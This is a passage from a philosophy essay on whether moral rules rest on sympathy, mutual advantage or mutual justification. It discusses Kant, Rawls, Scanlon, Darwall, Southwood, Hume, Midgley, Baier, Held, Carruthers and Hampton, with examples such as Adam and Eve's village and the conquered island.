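A simple egoist would not have paid to punish people he would never meet again. But the free rider had lived off the students' own contributions, so their anger could have been the kind of resentment Sugden describes. A bystander's anger would be better evidence of the wider feeling that Hume and Midgley had in mind. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues gave bystanders in 15 populations the chance to spend some of their own money to fine a player who had shared too little with somebody else. Some people in every population were willing to do it, though the numbers varied widely.

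*In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) had already reported large differences in what people consider a proper share. Henrich and other researchers ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. In the game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts the offer or leaves both with nothing. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who live and work largely in separate families, offered 26 per cent on average. The Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by detailed rules, offered 58 per cent. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where more of their living depended on cooperation outside the family. Among the Au and the Gnau of New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

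Those results fit Hume's view that people learn rules of justice from their usual dealings. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that a general sympathy leads people everywhere to the same standard. But the researchers could not assign people to hunt whales together, so they could not show that cooperative work caused the generous offers.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter repeated the punishment experiment with students in 16 cities around the world. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), they reported that people in some cities punished almost only free riders, while people in others punished those who gave the most as heavily as those who gave the least. This sometimes cancelled the increase in cooperation that punishment usually produces. Punishment of generous members was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation.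 Some of it may have been revenge by free riders who guessed, often correctly, who had fined them.

Willingness to punish can therefore sustain a bad custom as firmly as a good one, as we would expect from the folk theorem. If Adam began to refuse Eve his help every third year, his neighbours might well punish him. He could complain that the custom was unfair to him, but he would need a standard of fairness other than the village's existing practice.

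## Contracts based on respect for persons

Contractualists hold that a rule is fair only if people could justify it to everyone who has to live under it. This gives Adam a standard that doesn't depend on his village's customs or his bargaining power. Midgley objected to contracts between egoists who merely fear one another. People who want to justify themselves to each other are not egoists, so contractualists can accept her objection and still base morality on a kind of agreement. But they then have to explain why anyone would care about justifying himself, if not from sympathy.

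### Kant's devils and the man without sympathy

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the German philosopher from whom contractualists take the idea of respect for persons, thought that selfish beings could organise a state. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that even the problem of organising a state was soluble "even for a race of devils", as long as they were intelligent. Each devil wants general laws to protect him but secretly hopes to exempt himself. A good constitution sets these selfish aims against each other, so that the devils behave in public as if they didn't have them. For example, a devil who would like to bribe a tax collector holds back because his rivals would gladly expose him.

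Midgley conceded that prudent egoists could run schemes of mutual insurance, but she did not think this made them moral. Kant also distinguished lawful order from morality, writing that a good constitution makes each person "if not a morally good man, yet at least a good citizen". Midgley would say that Kant's self-interested, law-abiding devils lack sympathy for one another, while Kant would say that none of them keeps the law because he thinks he ought to.

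Kant separated these two motives in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He imagined a kind man whose own grief has made him numb to other people's troubles. The man still helps them, but only because it is his duty, and Kant wrote that his action then has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant next imagined a man who is indifferent by temperament to other people's suffering. He thought this man could also help from duty, and that his character would then be worth more than a naturally kind one.

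Kant thought that sympathy leads to the right action only by luck. He did not think, as readers often conclude, that kindness spoils a good deed. The American philosopher Barbara Herman gave the example of someone who kindly helps a stranger struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night, and who may therefore be helping a thief.

Kant's cold man is a counterexample to Midgley's claim that common standards require active sympathy, because he holds himself to such a standard without feeling sympathy. But he is imaginary, and Kant does not prove that a real person could be like him. Some philosophers have looked to autism for evidence on that point.

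Kant also did not think people should try to be like the cold man. In the *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797), he did admire the Stoic sage who, when he could not save his friend, asked, "What is it to me?" If I catch my friend's misery and cannot relieve it, two people suffer instead of one, and Kant saw no duty to add to the world's troubles. But he thought we have an indirect duty to cultivate sympathetic feelings, because they help us do what the thought of duty alone might not move us to do. He therefore said we should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or the places where poor people live. Someone who avoided all these places might sincerely intend to help anyone in need but rarely notice when a person needed help.

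This makes sympathy very useful to human beings but not the basis of their duties. Kant also wrote that a person with no *moral* feeling, meaning no pleasure or displeasure at the thought of having kept or broken the moral law, would be morally dead. So he came closer to Midgley than his reputation suggests, but the feeling he required is about one's own conduct and need not involve concern for anyone's suffering.

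### Rawls's parties and Rawls's citizens

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described the people in his original position as "mutually disinterested", meaning that they take no interest in one another's interests. They resemble Gauthier's bargainers in this respect, but they do not know who they will turn out to be, so Midgley's objection does not apply to them in the same way. A party who cares nothing about hospital cleaners will still want cleaners to have decent wages, because she may be one. Rawls thought that mutual disinterest combined with this ignorance had much the same effect as benevolence, and let him assume less about human kindness.

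The parties exist only in the thought experiment. The citizens who live under the principles have what Rawls called a sense of justice, a settled desire to act on principles they would have chosen in the original position. The parties know this, so they can choose principles without worrying that everyone will cheat. Hobbes needed a sovereign to remove that worry, and Gauthier needed an argument about dispositions. Rawls instead had to explain how people could come to have a sense of justice.

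His explanation begins with a child whose parents plainly love him and care for his good. The child comes to love them in return, and feels guilty when he disobeys them. Later, when he sees others doing their share in schools, teams and workplaces, he comes to trust and like them, and feels guilty if he lets them down. Finally he understands that just institutions benefit him and the people he cares about, and he becomes attached to the principles behind them. He can then feel guilty about cheating a stranger he has no particular fondness for.

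Midgley could accept nearly all of this, because in it affection comes first and understanding widens its effects. Rawls also agreed with her about egoists. He argued that people who acted justly only when it suited them would be incapable of resentment or indignation, because anyone who feels these emotions believes that somebody has done wrong. An egoist whose wallet is stolen can be furious, but he can't sincerely complain of injustice.

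But Rawls's citizens don't need to feel sympathy for everyone they owe justice to. The affection that formed their sense of justice was mostly for a few people close to them. His account is also a theory of how human beings develop. It gives us reason to expect that an unloved child would be less likely to acquire a sense of justice, but it doesn't show that every possible creature would have to acquire one in the same way.

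The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon had a different worry about the original position. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) describes the parties as trying to do as well as possible for themselves, so that they consider other people's reasons only because they might turn out to be those people. He had long doubted that this adequately modelled justifying oneself to others. Suppose a village of a thousand people makes one of them, chosen by lot, empty all the cesspits for life. Someone who did not yet know who would be chosen might think this a good gamble. The person chosen may still have a fair complaint, and telling him that the odds were in his favour does not answer it.

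### Scanlon's test

Scanlon therefore removed the veil. In his theory, people know who they are and look for principles they could justify to one another. These are principles "that no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement" (*What We Owe to Each Other*, 1998, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An act is wrong if any such set of principles would forbid it. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen gives lying and stealing as examples, since people who do these things act in ways they cannot justify to others.

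Scanlon now somewhat regrets having called his view contractualism, because the name suggests that morality depends on an agreement, actual or imaginary. He thinks it depends on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, shows why actual agreement isn't enough to make an action right. Some people are so modest that they don't object when others mistreat them. If an action were right whenever the people it affected accepted it, it would be right to take advantage of these modest people.

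Adam may be one of these people. Everyone in his village sincerely thinks it fair that Eve, whose family is grander, rests every third year. To apply Scanlon's test, we compare that rule with an alternative and ask how much each would burden the person who does worst under it. We can use the payoffs for repeated dealings to represent these burdens.

| Rule | Adam's yearly average | Eve's yearly average |
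|---|---|---|
| Grander families may rest every third year | 1⅓ | 2⅓ |
| Everyone helps every year | 2 | 2 |

Adam can object to the first rule because he loses ⅔ a year under it and ends up much worse off than Eve. Eve can object that she loses ⅓ a year under the second, but she would still do as well as Adam. His objection is stronger, so he could reasonably reject her privilege, even though he has never thought of objecting.

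This result depends on comparing the two rules with each other. If Adam refused to deal with Eve, he would get only 1, so he does better under her privilege than with no arrangement. According to Scanlon, the political philosopher Gerald Gaus required only that everyone have sufficient reason to prefer a rule to having no rule on the matter. Judged by the payoffs alone, Eve's privilege would meet that requirement. Scanlon calls his own form of justification "interactive" because each person has to weigh his objections against those of everyone else, whether or not he cares about them. He thinks that neither Gaus nor Gauthier required this.

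Scanlon wouldn't use a single scale of payoffs, because he denies that well-being is the only ground for an objection. People can also object that a principle would leave them with no control over their own bodies, or unable to rely on what others tell them. Suikkanen identifies two limits on these objections. Nobody can object to a principle on the ground that it permits others to wrong him, because the test is supposed to determine what is wrong. And each person can object only on his own behalf, so different people's objections can't be added together.

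In one of Scanlon's best-known examples, Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to help him is to stop the broadcast for fifteen minutes, which would deprive millions of viewers of a little pleasure. Someone who felt equal sympathy for everybody might add up the viewers' disappointment and leave Jones where he was. Scanlon compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and concludes that we have to help Jones because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

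The ban on adding up complaints causes trouble in other cases. Suikkanen takes one from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of two vaccines. The first would save them all but paralyse one leg of each. The second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed but would fail for the rest, so about a thousand would die. Death is worse than a paralysed leg, so Scanlon's test seems to favour the first vaccine, yet Suikkanen thinks most of us would choose the second. The good odds seem to justify that choice to every child's parents beforehand, so Scanlon's objection to gambling behind the veil cannot hold in every case.

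### Promises and the full barn

Gauthier's farmer shows why Scanlon tests principles instead of single acts. The farmer's barn is already full, but he has promised to help with his neighbour's harvest. If we looked only at this harvest, we might find that a week of rest was worth more to him than his help was to the neighbour. But people also want to be able to give assurances and rely on them. If everyone accepted a principle that allowed people to break a promise whenever it suited them, nobody could rely on an assurance, and many people would be worse off. The farmer has a weaker objection to a principle forbidding this, because he could have avoided its burden by not promising.

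The principle must allow some exceptions. Suikkanen mentions a man who would have to leave a child to drown to meet a friend at a café on time. The child could reject a principle that required the man to keep walking. But Scanlon argues that people could also reject a principle that released us from a promise whenever somebody else would benefit more, because promises would then be almost worthless. The right principle lies between these two, and Scanlon doesn't think we can state its exceptions exactly in advance. We have to ask whether the need is serious enough to justify the loss of security that an exception would cause.

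A critic might say that this only restates what everyone already believes about promises. Scanlon replies that he is explaining *why* they should believe it. He also admits that the same method can support conclusions that few people believe. Since those in desperate need usually have stronger objections than those who would have to help them, Elizabeth Ashford has argued that his theory requires exceedingly large sacrifices from the well-off. She regards this as an appropriate response to the world as it is, but objects that the theory would ask too much even in a better one. (In any case, it is hard to reconcile with spending more on toys for one's own children than on the destitute, which Midgley observed that most of us find normal.)

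### The wish to justify oneself

The farmer now knows he can't justify staying at home, but he may ask why that should bother him. Suikkanen explains that any answer faces a dilemma named after the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard, who wrote about the problem in 1912. If we tell the farmer to help because it is right, we have told him nothing new. If we tell him that his neighbours will shun him otherwise, we have given him a reason, but not the kind a decent person has for keeping a promise.

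Scanlon's first answer, in his 1982 essay *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, was that most people strongly want to be able to justify their actions to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. As evidence, he said that people will make heavy sacrifices to avoid admitting that their conduct or institutions are unjustifiable. They plainly will, but this shows only that people want to *think* themselves justified. Slave-owners, for example, wrote whole books defending slavery instead of freeing their slaves.

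In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon put less weight on desire and more on reasons. He argued that people who live by principles that no one could reasonably reject have a relationship of mutual recognition, and that this relationship is worth having. Vandieken (2022) quotes his description of it as being "in unity with our fellow creatures". Suikkanen explains its value with an idea from Philippa Foot, who pointed out that a victim can suffer a second evil besides the original harm. For example, a tenant whose landlord illegally evicts her loses her home. If he also shrugs when she protests, she suffers the second evil of learning that her objections don't matter to him.

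### Making claims on one another

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall argued in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that we already treat people as having this kind of standing whenever we hold them accountable. Suppose a man on a bus is standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him feel sorry for you. He would then have a reason to relieve your pain, but he would have the same reason if a suitcase had fallen on your foot. You could instead tell him to move because it is *your* foot. You would then be making a claim on him, and his reason to move would depend on your authority to make it.

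Darwall thought that when you make a claim of this sort, you assume that the man can understand that you have the authority to make it, and that he can move because of your claim and not just because he is afraid you'll hit him. If you blame him for not moving, you also assume that he could see for himself that he was at fault. And you assume that you are speaking from a point of view that he can share, and from which he can make claims on you. Darwall called the ability to do all this second-personal competence. On his account, people can properly hold each other accountable only if they both have it.

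Kant's devils do not need this competence. They can threaten each other into obeying the law, as a farmer keeps cattle off a road with an electric fence. Darwall took a similar point from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist, who held that fear of punishment can compel a person but cannot put him under an obligation unless he also recognises that he would deserve the punishment. If Pufendorf is right, Hobbes's sovereign can make people keep their covenants without making them feel obliged to.

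Darwall's account also helps make sense of the resentment Sugden's driver feels toward anyone who pushes in at a crossroads. We could learn nothing about morality from mere annoyance, which he might also feel at a fallen tree, but if he thinks the other driver *owed* him his turn, he has already made a claim. He can make it without sympathy for her, though he probably needs some empathy to judge how the situation looked to her. Similarly, a judge can fairly hold to account a man she detests.

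However, an assumption can be unavoidable in some practice and still be false. For example, people shout at jammed printers as if printers had duties, which they do not. It is also unclear whether holding someone accountable commits you to treating him as an equal. A sergeant can blame a private for disobeying an order without conceding that the private may give orders to him. Darwall answers that the private must be able to accept the sergeant's authority as a free and rational person, but soldiers with no concept of equality might not see why. Finally, an egoist could avoid all these commitments by never blaming anyone and using rewards and threats instead. He would have to give up sincere complaint, but Darwall has not shown that the egoist must regard this as a loss.

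### Reason or sociability

Midgley might say that the wish to justify oneself is the form sociability takes in an animal that can talk. Some of the evidence supports her. Suikkanen defends Scanlon's account with Philip Pettit's observation that we "shrink from the gaze of another" when we can't justify what we have done to them. He also cites James Lenman's point that people who keep to justifiable principles earn trust and cooperation. We would expect both shame in front of others and a desire for their trust in a species that has always lived in groups.

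But if sociability means enjoying and trusting the company of others, a person can have it without the wish to justify oneself, or the wish without it. A popular host may love company and still swindle his guests. A nurse who reports a dangerous surgeon may lose every friend on the ward, even though none of them could reasonably object to what she did. She wants to *deserve* her colleagues' acceptance, even if she has to do without their company. Suikkanen emphasises that people often reject justifications they ought to accept, so living by Scanlon's principles does not guarantee harmony.

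Midgley has a better reply, because she thought being social involved more than liking company. She wrote that morality needs "a willingness and a capacity to look for shared solutions" to conflicts, which is very nearly Scanlon's motive. If this is also what she meant by being naturally social, then Scanlon agrees with her that a moral agent has to be social, but they disagree about whether it must be social by nature and whether such a willingness requires active sympathy.

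Scanlon holds that the nurse is moved by a judgment about reasons. She sees that the patients could object to her silence, and she needs no further desire to be one of the group. Followers of Hume would deny that a judgment alone can move her. Even if Scanlon is right, human beings may be able to recognise such reasons only because of their evolution and upbringing, as Rawls's account suggests. Children learn arithmetic from people they trust, but seven and five make twelve whether or not they trust anyone. Similarly, a person's response to others may be perfectly rational even if he could not have had it without a social childhood. If so, other creatures might come to recognise the same reasons in some other way.

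### The person who doesn't care

Frank Snare (1977), in *Dissolving the Moral Contract*, described an immoralist who is particularly difficult to argue with because he has no unusual opinions about justice and can see what would be fair about as well as anyone else. When someone tells him that he is acting unfairly, he regards the complaint as irrelevant, not as outweighed by something else. Snare suspected that when such a man asks why he should be just, he isn't really looking for an answer.

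Scanlon wanted to explain the reasons that most people already recognise, and why we think it so serious when someone fails to recognise them. He did not claim to have an argument that would convert such a person, whom he calls the amoralist. Someone who sees nothing in music is missing something, but musicians have no great cause for alarm. The amoralist, by contrast, sees no reason to care whether his conduct is justifiable to us. He may be polite and may never harm us, but our objections would not count with him if he had something to gain. His indifference therefore affects his relations with everyone, including people who share all his other tastes.

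According to Scanlon, the amoralist fails to see that he has good reason to care about justifying himself, but he doesn't contradict himself. Kant wanted to show more than this by deriving morality from what any rational agent must accept. Scanlon finds the attempt unconvincing. He suspects that people are really attracted by Kant's picture of a community whose members treat each other as ends in themselves, and that they accept it for much the same reasons they might accept Scanlon's own account. Gauthier at least tried to argue from the amoralist's own interests, whereas Scanlon can only tell him that he is overlooking something important.

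### Southwood's dilemma

The Australian philosopher Nicholas Southwood thinks that both families of contract theory fail, for opposite reasons. In his book *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* (2010), he set two conditions for a successful theory. The theory must describe morality accurately, including the authority of moral rules over us and the role of concern for others. It must also explain why acts are right or wrong without assuming the answer.

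Theories such as Gauthier's fail the first condition because they give us the wrong kind of reason. If the farmer helps his neighbour because being trustworthy benefits him, his reason is ultimately about himself. Most of us think he should help because he promised *her*. Theories such as Scanlon's include the right kind of reason, but Southwood argues that they do so by assuming the morality they are supposed to explain. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* summarises his charge, people can reasonably reject a norm only if it is immoral, so being rejectable cannot be what makes it immoral.

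Scanlon has a partial defence. When Adam objects to Eve's privilege, he can point to the work he has to do without any return, and he doesn't need to say that the privilege is unjust. But we still have to decide that his objection defeats hers, and we do that by treating his burdens as no less important than those of someone from a grander family. Eve's grandfather might have rejected that assumption and thought it reasonable to do so.

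Scanlon concedes that any opinion about what would be a satisfactory reason to accept morality "is in a broad sense a moral view", though not one about which acts are right or wrong. He reaches this point through his disagreement with Gaus. Under Gaus's theory, a single person who thinks the needy undeserving can block any duty to help them. Gaus thought that respect for that person required this, but Scanlon asks about respect for the people in need. He can't settle the matter without some idea of how we have reason to live together. Southwood thinks this kind of answer isn't fundamental enough. Scanlon replies that he doesn't see how anyone could go deeper, and calls claims about reasons the bedrock on which we must stand, "or perhaps I should say the shifting sand".

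### The deliberative alternative

Southwood's *Contractualism for Us As We Are* starts from the norms of good discussion. It says that an act is wrong if we would agree to live by a common code forbidding it if we were all perfectly "deliberatively rational". People who deliberate perfectly are sincere and make themselves understood. They try to persuade each other and are open to persuasion, and they examine their own attitudes and try to make them consistent. Southwood hopes that these norms will make people's agreement worth respecting without requiring them to start with moral beliefs. These norms are norms of deliberation in the way that rules of evidence are norms of inquiry.

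Southwood also needed to explain why such an imaginary discussion should matter to anyone. Following Darwall, he argued that we have to see ourselves as people who deliberate with others, and who therefore share authority with them and are accountable to them. He called this relation deliberative citizenship. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews liked the idea of basing the authority of morality on norms of deliberation, but did not think people had to put deliberative citizenship first. A woman may also think of herself as a mother, an American and a philosopher. If she cares more about being a mother than about being a deliberative citizen, and the two conflict, Southwood hasn't shown that she would be irrational to put her children first.

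The reviewer also doubted that perfect deliberators would agree on a single code. Honest and intelligent people weigh the same values differently, and may reach different conclusions if they consider the arguments in a different order. If several codes would be acceptable, some people will have to live under one they think is second best, and Southwood needs to explain to them why they should.

Suikkanen objects that perfect deliberators would never bribe or threaten each other and would all know this, so they would have no reason to include a rule against it. Yet bribery and threats are wrong for us. Southwood answers that such a rule might still help keep people from becoming tempted. It could also express what they value, as a ban on torture does even in a country where nobody is likely to torture anyone.

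Southwood thinks a related problem is harder. People who were perfect at deliberating would probably agree to settle their conflicts through long discussions among everybody. Real people often have no time for this, and if they tried it the loudest speaker would usually win. Southwood suggests treating the perfect deliberators as advisers. He borrows an example of a squash player who can't shake hands with a victorious opponent without punching her. A better version of the player would shake hands, but would advise the real one to walk away and cool down. Similarly, the deliberators might choose a code for people with our faults. Southwood recognises that this has dangers, including what he calls "the concessional fallacy". Advisers who make allowances for our lack of time might also have to make them for our greed.

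Scanlon doubts that this avoids the original difficulty, because he thinks Southwood's theory also ultimately rests on claims about our reasons for living with others in a certain way. A clever devil of the kind Kant imagined could still take part in a discussion, learn what persuades the others and pretend to be sincere. We can't appeal to the outcome of a sincere discussion to explain why he should be sincere when a lie would serve him better. Southwood can reply, probably correctly, that the devil isn't really deliberating with anyone, but the devil needn't care. Southwood's norms may require fewer assumptions than Scanlon's idea of reasonableness, but they still appeal only to someone who already regards other people as worth reasoning with.

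### Respect and active sympathy

The contractualists therefore concede much to Midgley. Kant's well-governed devils have no morality, Rawls's egoists can't sincerely complain of injustice, and Scanlon treats self-interest as the wrong kind of reason for doing right. None of the three has an argument that would bring a consistent egoist into the moral community, which gives some support to Midgley's view that its members need more than fear and calculation.

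Contract theories based on respect deny that members of a moral community must have active sympathy for one another. Kant's cold man acts from respect for duty, and Rawls's citizen has a sense of justice that extends to people he doesn't care for. Scanlon's nurse wants to be able to justify herself to patients she may not like. Unlike an egoist, all three give weight to other people's claims even when they gain nothing by it, but they can do so without being moved by those people's pain.

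Midgley's chapter in the *Companion* that Singer edited contains support for both sides. When she lists the motives that egoist theorists ignore, she describes them as arising from "consideration for the claims of others", and she puts "a sense of justice" first, with compassion and sympathy as separate items. This description fits the contractualists' view very well. Later, she writes that the standards behind a common morality all require active sympathy. To defend that stronger claim against the contractualists, she would have to show that a person who had never felt sympathy for anyone could not have a sense of justice.

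## Whether a bargain leaves out those with nothing to offer

A person can have a strong sense of justice and still think he owes justice to very few people. Roman jurists, for example, worked out fair terms for loans and partnerships while slaves served them. Any account of moral rules therefore has to explain whom the rules protect. Contractarians who derive duties from mutual advantage face the uncomfortable conclusion that someone who can neither help nor harm the bargainers has no claim on them.

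### Creatures too weak to resent us

Hume described the problem in the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume thought that "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us, and that they could own nothing we chose to take. He argued that society requires some degree of equality, and here one side would command and the other obey.

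Hume said that this was plainly our situation with regard to animals. He added that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians had *tempted* them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to the Indians, and that they had then thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. "Tempted" suggests that he thought they were wrong. But on his account their mistake was about how strong the Indians were, and with better muskets they might not have been mistaken. (The same reasoning would leave human beings with no claim to justice against anything far stronger than themselves, machines included.)

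Gauthier accepted that his own theory leaves out those with nothing to offer. He wrote in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He did not recommend cruelty to them, and his theory allows a bargainer to be as kind to them as he likes, but it gives them no grounds for complaint if he isn't.

Two cases illustrate the problem. In one, an infant lies on the road outside a village. Her parents are dead, she has no other relatives, and nobody in the village knows her. In the other, invaders with better weapons have conquered an island. The infant has nothing to offer for at least some years. The islanders farm and fish as well as anyone, so they have plenty to offer, but they cannot withhold it from the invaders.

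Suppose that the islanders, if left free, would give the invaders 30 sacks of grain a year for tools that cost the invaders the equivalent of 5 sacks, a gain of 25. Under guard, the islanders would work less well and grow only 80 sacks, and they need 40 of those to stay alive. If the guards cost 20 sacks, the invaders get the remaining 20 by force and do better to trade. If better guns reduce that cost to 10, the invaders get 30 by force and do better to enslave the islanders, who would lose their rights because guarding them had become cheaper.

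Gauthier's proviso forbids people to profit by making others worse off, but it appeals only to those who want willing partners. Murray (1995), in *Occurrent Contractarianism*, offers a rule that sounds more generous. An act is moral only if everyone it concerns agrees to it, or if we can reasonably assume they would. The invasion fails this test. But Murray also wants morality to serve each person's actual interests, and he calls the question of who counts as concerned "a crucial matter". Invaders who have nothing to gain from the islanders' consent have no self-interested reason to count them as concerned.

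### Crusoe's island

Philosophers can leave people out of a theory without meaning to. In *Duties Concerning Islands*, Midgley (1983) pointed out that the Greek philosophers barely raised the problem of slavery, although it bore directly on their inquiries into political justice. Even its critics tended to conclude that someone should look into it one day, and she thought Rawls's remark about our relations with animals and nature seemed to postpone the question in the same way. She wrote that natural inertia is "as strong as gravitation" when it coincides with vested interest.

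Midgley began by asking whether Robinson Crusoe had any duties while he was alone. She invented a diary entry in which he sets fire to the whole island before sailing away, because he wants to see how it will burn. Most readers will feel that he has done something wrong, though he has broken no agreement and injured no other person. Midgley then listed nineteen kinds of beings and things towards which we may have duties that a contract does not easily explain. The list starts with the dead, posterity, children and the senile, goes on to animals, plants, works of art and rivers, and ends with oneself and God. She observed that these outnumber the adults who can sign contracts.

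A contractarian could dispute much of the list. Our duty not to slash a painting may be a duty to the people who would like to see it, and a decent person can doubt that we owe anything to a river. It is much harder to doubt that we owe something to a child. If we do, even though a child can't make a contract, then that inability isn't enough to exclude the others, and the contractarian needs another reason for excluding each of them.

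Midgley's own account of who belongs to the moral community does not depend on bargaining power. *The Mixed Community* (McElwain, 2016) describes her view of human beings as social animals who share their social and ecological surroundings with many other species. A sheepdog, for example, belongs to a farm because it lives and works there. Clark, in *Humanity*, likewise denies that a merely contractual theory justifies our neglect of other creatures, and he prefers affection to self-interest as a basis for ethics. But people feel more affection for some creatures than for others, and the invaders may well be fonder of their dogs than of the islanders.

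### Care before contract

In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes asked his readers to consider men as if they had just sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other. The philosophers Annette Baier and Virginia Held objected that nobody starts life like that. Everyone who has made a bargain was once a baby and was fed by others for years without any agreement.

Baier argued in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) that to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to their ill will without expecting it. An infant trusts whoever feeds it long before it can understand a promise. Baier thought moral philosophers had written so much about contracts because most of these philosophers were men who dealt mostly with other men, as equals and at some distance. She regarded the contract as a late and rather special device for making trust less risky. Two traders who sign an agreement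 still have to trust the witnesses and the court, because they can't sign a further agreement with everyone involved.

In "Non-contractual Society" (1987), Held suggested looking at society through the relation between a child and whoever mothers it, who could be a man, instead of the relation between buyer and seller. The child doesn't choose this relation, and neither can simply switch to someone better. The person mothering uses their power to make the child less dependent on them. Held wanted to show that the contract describes one part of life, which theorists had mistaken for the pattern of all the rest. She did not want citizens to treat one another as children.

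Baier and Held are surely right that every human life begins in someone's care. A contractarian can answer, as he answered Midgley, that the history of the bargainers doesn't settle which rules they have reason to accept. But he can't treat the care of infants as an optional kindness, because a society without it would end with its first generation. Bargainers might pay for children as they pay for roads, since they will need someone to support them when they are old. That gives them a reason to want enough children but not to want any particular child, and a village with plenty of babies may gain nothing by fetching the one in the basket.

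An argument from care helps the islanders less, since all the invaders may have had devoted mothers. Baier did propose a test that applies here. She thought trust was rotten if it lasted only because one party could threaten the other or was hiding something. The invaders' rule fails this test, but the islanders also need a claim to their land. People who have been robbed presumably want justice too, and the title of Baier's 1987 essay, "The Need for More than Justice", suggests that she saw care as an addition to justice.

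### Bargaining for those one loves

Bargainers may also protect the weak because they love some of them. Even Gauthier's non-tuists can care about people outside the bargain, as the mother selling her car cared about her daughter. Rawls had the parties behind his veil of ignorance choose for family lines.

In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue* (1992), the philosopher Peter Carruthers defends Rawls's device against the charge that it is an arbitrary fix. The parties know the general facts of human life, so they know they will probably have children and care intensely about them. They would therefore insist on rights for all descendants of rational agents, which means all human beings. But Carruthers doubts this works in Scanlon's theory, where people know who they are. A man sure he will never have children might reject rights for babies, just as a man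 indifferent to art might reject rights for paintings.

Parental love may also make things worse for outsiders, as Hume noticed. An invader who wants to leave his daughter a large estate has a strong motive to seize the islanders' fields. Parental love doesn't help the infant in the basket either, because none of the bargainers loves her.

### Carruthers's case for every human being

Carruthers wanted to include all human beings without relying on anyone's love for a particular child. He starts from the contractualism of Rawls and Scanlon rather than that of Hobbes. A rational agent, in his sense, can govern its behaviour by universal rules such as "Don't tell lies" and can consider what would happen if a community generally adopted them. In *The Animals Issue*, a later essay with the same title as the book, he argues that all rational agents have the same moral standing, whatever group they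 belong to. Any rational agents who were denied standing by a rule, including Martians if there were any, could reasonably reject it. The islanders therefore have moral standing whether or not they are dangerous, and so do Hume's weaker creatures, since Hume said that they were rational.

Infants can't reason about rules, so Carruthers needs a separate argument for them. His main one is about social stability. Moral rules are supposed to keep the peace, and they can do that only if people can live by them without being brainwashed. Suppose the law protected babies only as it protects property. Officials could then use a baby in a painful medical experiment as long as they compensated its parents. The parents would resist with violence, and others would join them.

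Carruthers's 1992 chapter uses an example to distinguish a child from a possession. A man is trapped in a mine shaft, and a Mercedes blocks the only way out. Its owner cherishes it and will not be back for five days. The man may destroy the car if he has to, and the owner ought to see that this was reasonable. But no parent could be expected to think it reasonable for the man to kill their child if the child were blocking the way out instead.

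The argument can be extended to the infant in the basket, who has no parents to fight for her. Parents know they may die while their children are small, so they would hardly accept a rule that protected children only while their parents were alive. Since Carruthers gives the islanders a veto too, their orphans have the same protection as everyone else's.

Carruthers also argues that there is no sharp boundary between a baby and an adult, or between a dull adult and a severely disabled one. We could in theory give people rights in proportion to their ability to reason, but he thinks this would be dangerous in practice, because most people "are not very deeply theoretical" and would soon find excuses to exclude anyone they considered deviant or stupid. Rational agents would therefore choose the simpler rule that every human being has rights.

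An anthropologist might object that many societies have practised infanticide without collapsing. Carruthers replies that custom and religion kept those societies stable, and that people who are free to question every belief can no longer rely on such support. He adds that these societies were close to starvation and withdrew help from infants rather than killing them. But prosperous families in ancient Greece and Rome also abandoned newborns. His point about custom is better, but it makes the rights of infants depend on a prediction about how modern people would behave.

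Carruthers tests his theory on Astrid, an astronaut who has left the solar system for ever with her grandfather on board. He becomes senile, and she thinks of using him as a dart-board. Nobody will ever find out, so her act cannot cause riots or a slide into barbarism. Carruthers can say that she would violate her grandfather's rights, because rational agents would have granted rights to every human being. He also insists that people who receive their rights by this indirect route are not second-class members. But the wrong surely has more to do with the old man himself than with public order on Earth.

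Carruthers sums up his position as "Humans in, animals out". He excludes animals on the grounds that people rarely love their pets as much as their relatives and that keeping pets may be only a local custom. Yet he agrees that it would be wrong for Astrid to throw darts at her cat. In *Contractualism and Character*, another chapter of the book, he argues that some actions are seriously wrong simply because of what they reveal about the agent. He admits that people ordinarily think the wrong lies in what happens to the animal, so anyone who accepts his explanation has to give up part of that belief.

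### A test for exploitation

Jean Hampton, an American philosopher, used the idea of a contract for a narrower purpose. In "Feminist Contractarianism" (1993), she asked people who already have a relationship to set aside their affection and sense of duty and imagine making an informed, unforced agreement about how they share its burdens and benefits. She asked whether each of them, considering only their own interests, could reasonably accept the current arrangement. If one of them could not, the other is exploiting that person. Hampton worried about people who let others use them because they think being good means looking after others.

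This resembles Gauthier's concern about people who love too generously, but Hampton based hers on Kant's view that each person has a worth that doesn't depend on being useful to anybody. The islanders can therefore appeal to her test however cheap it becomes to guard them, because nobody would freely agree to grow grain at gunpoint.

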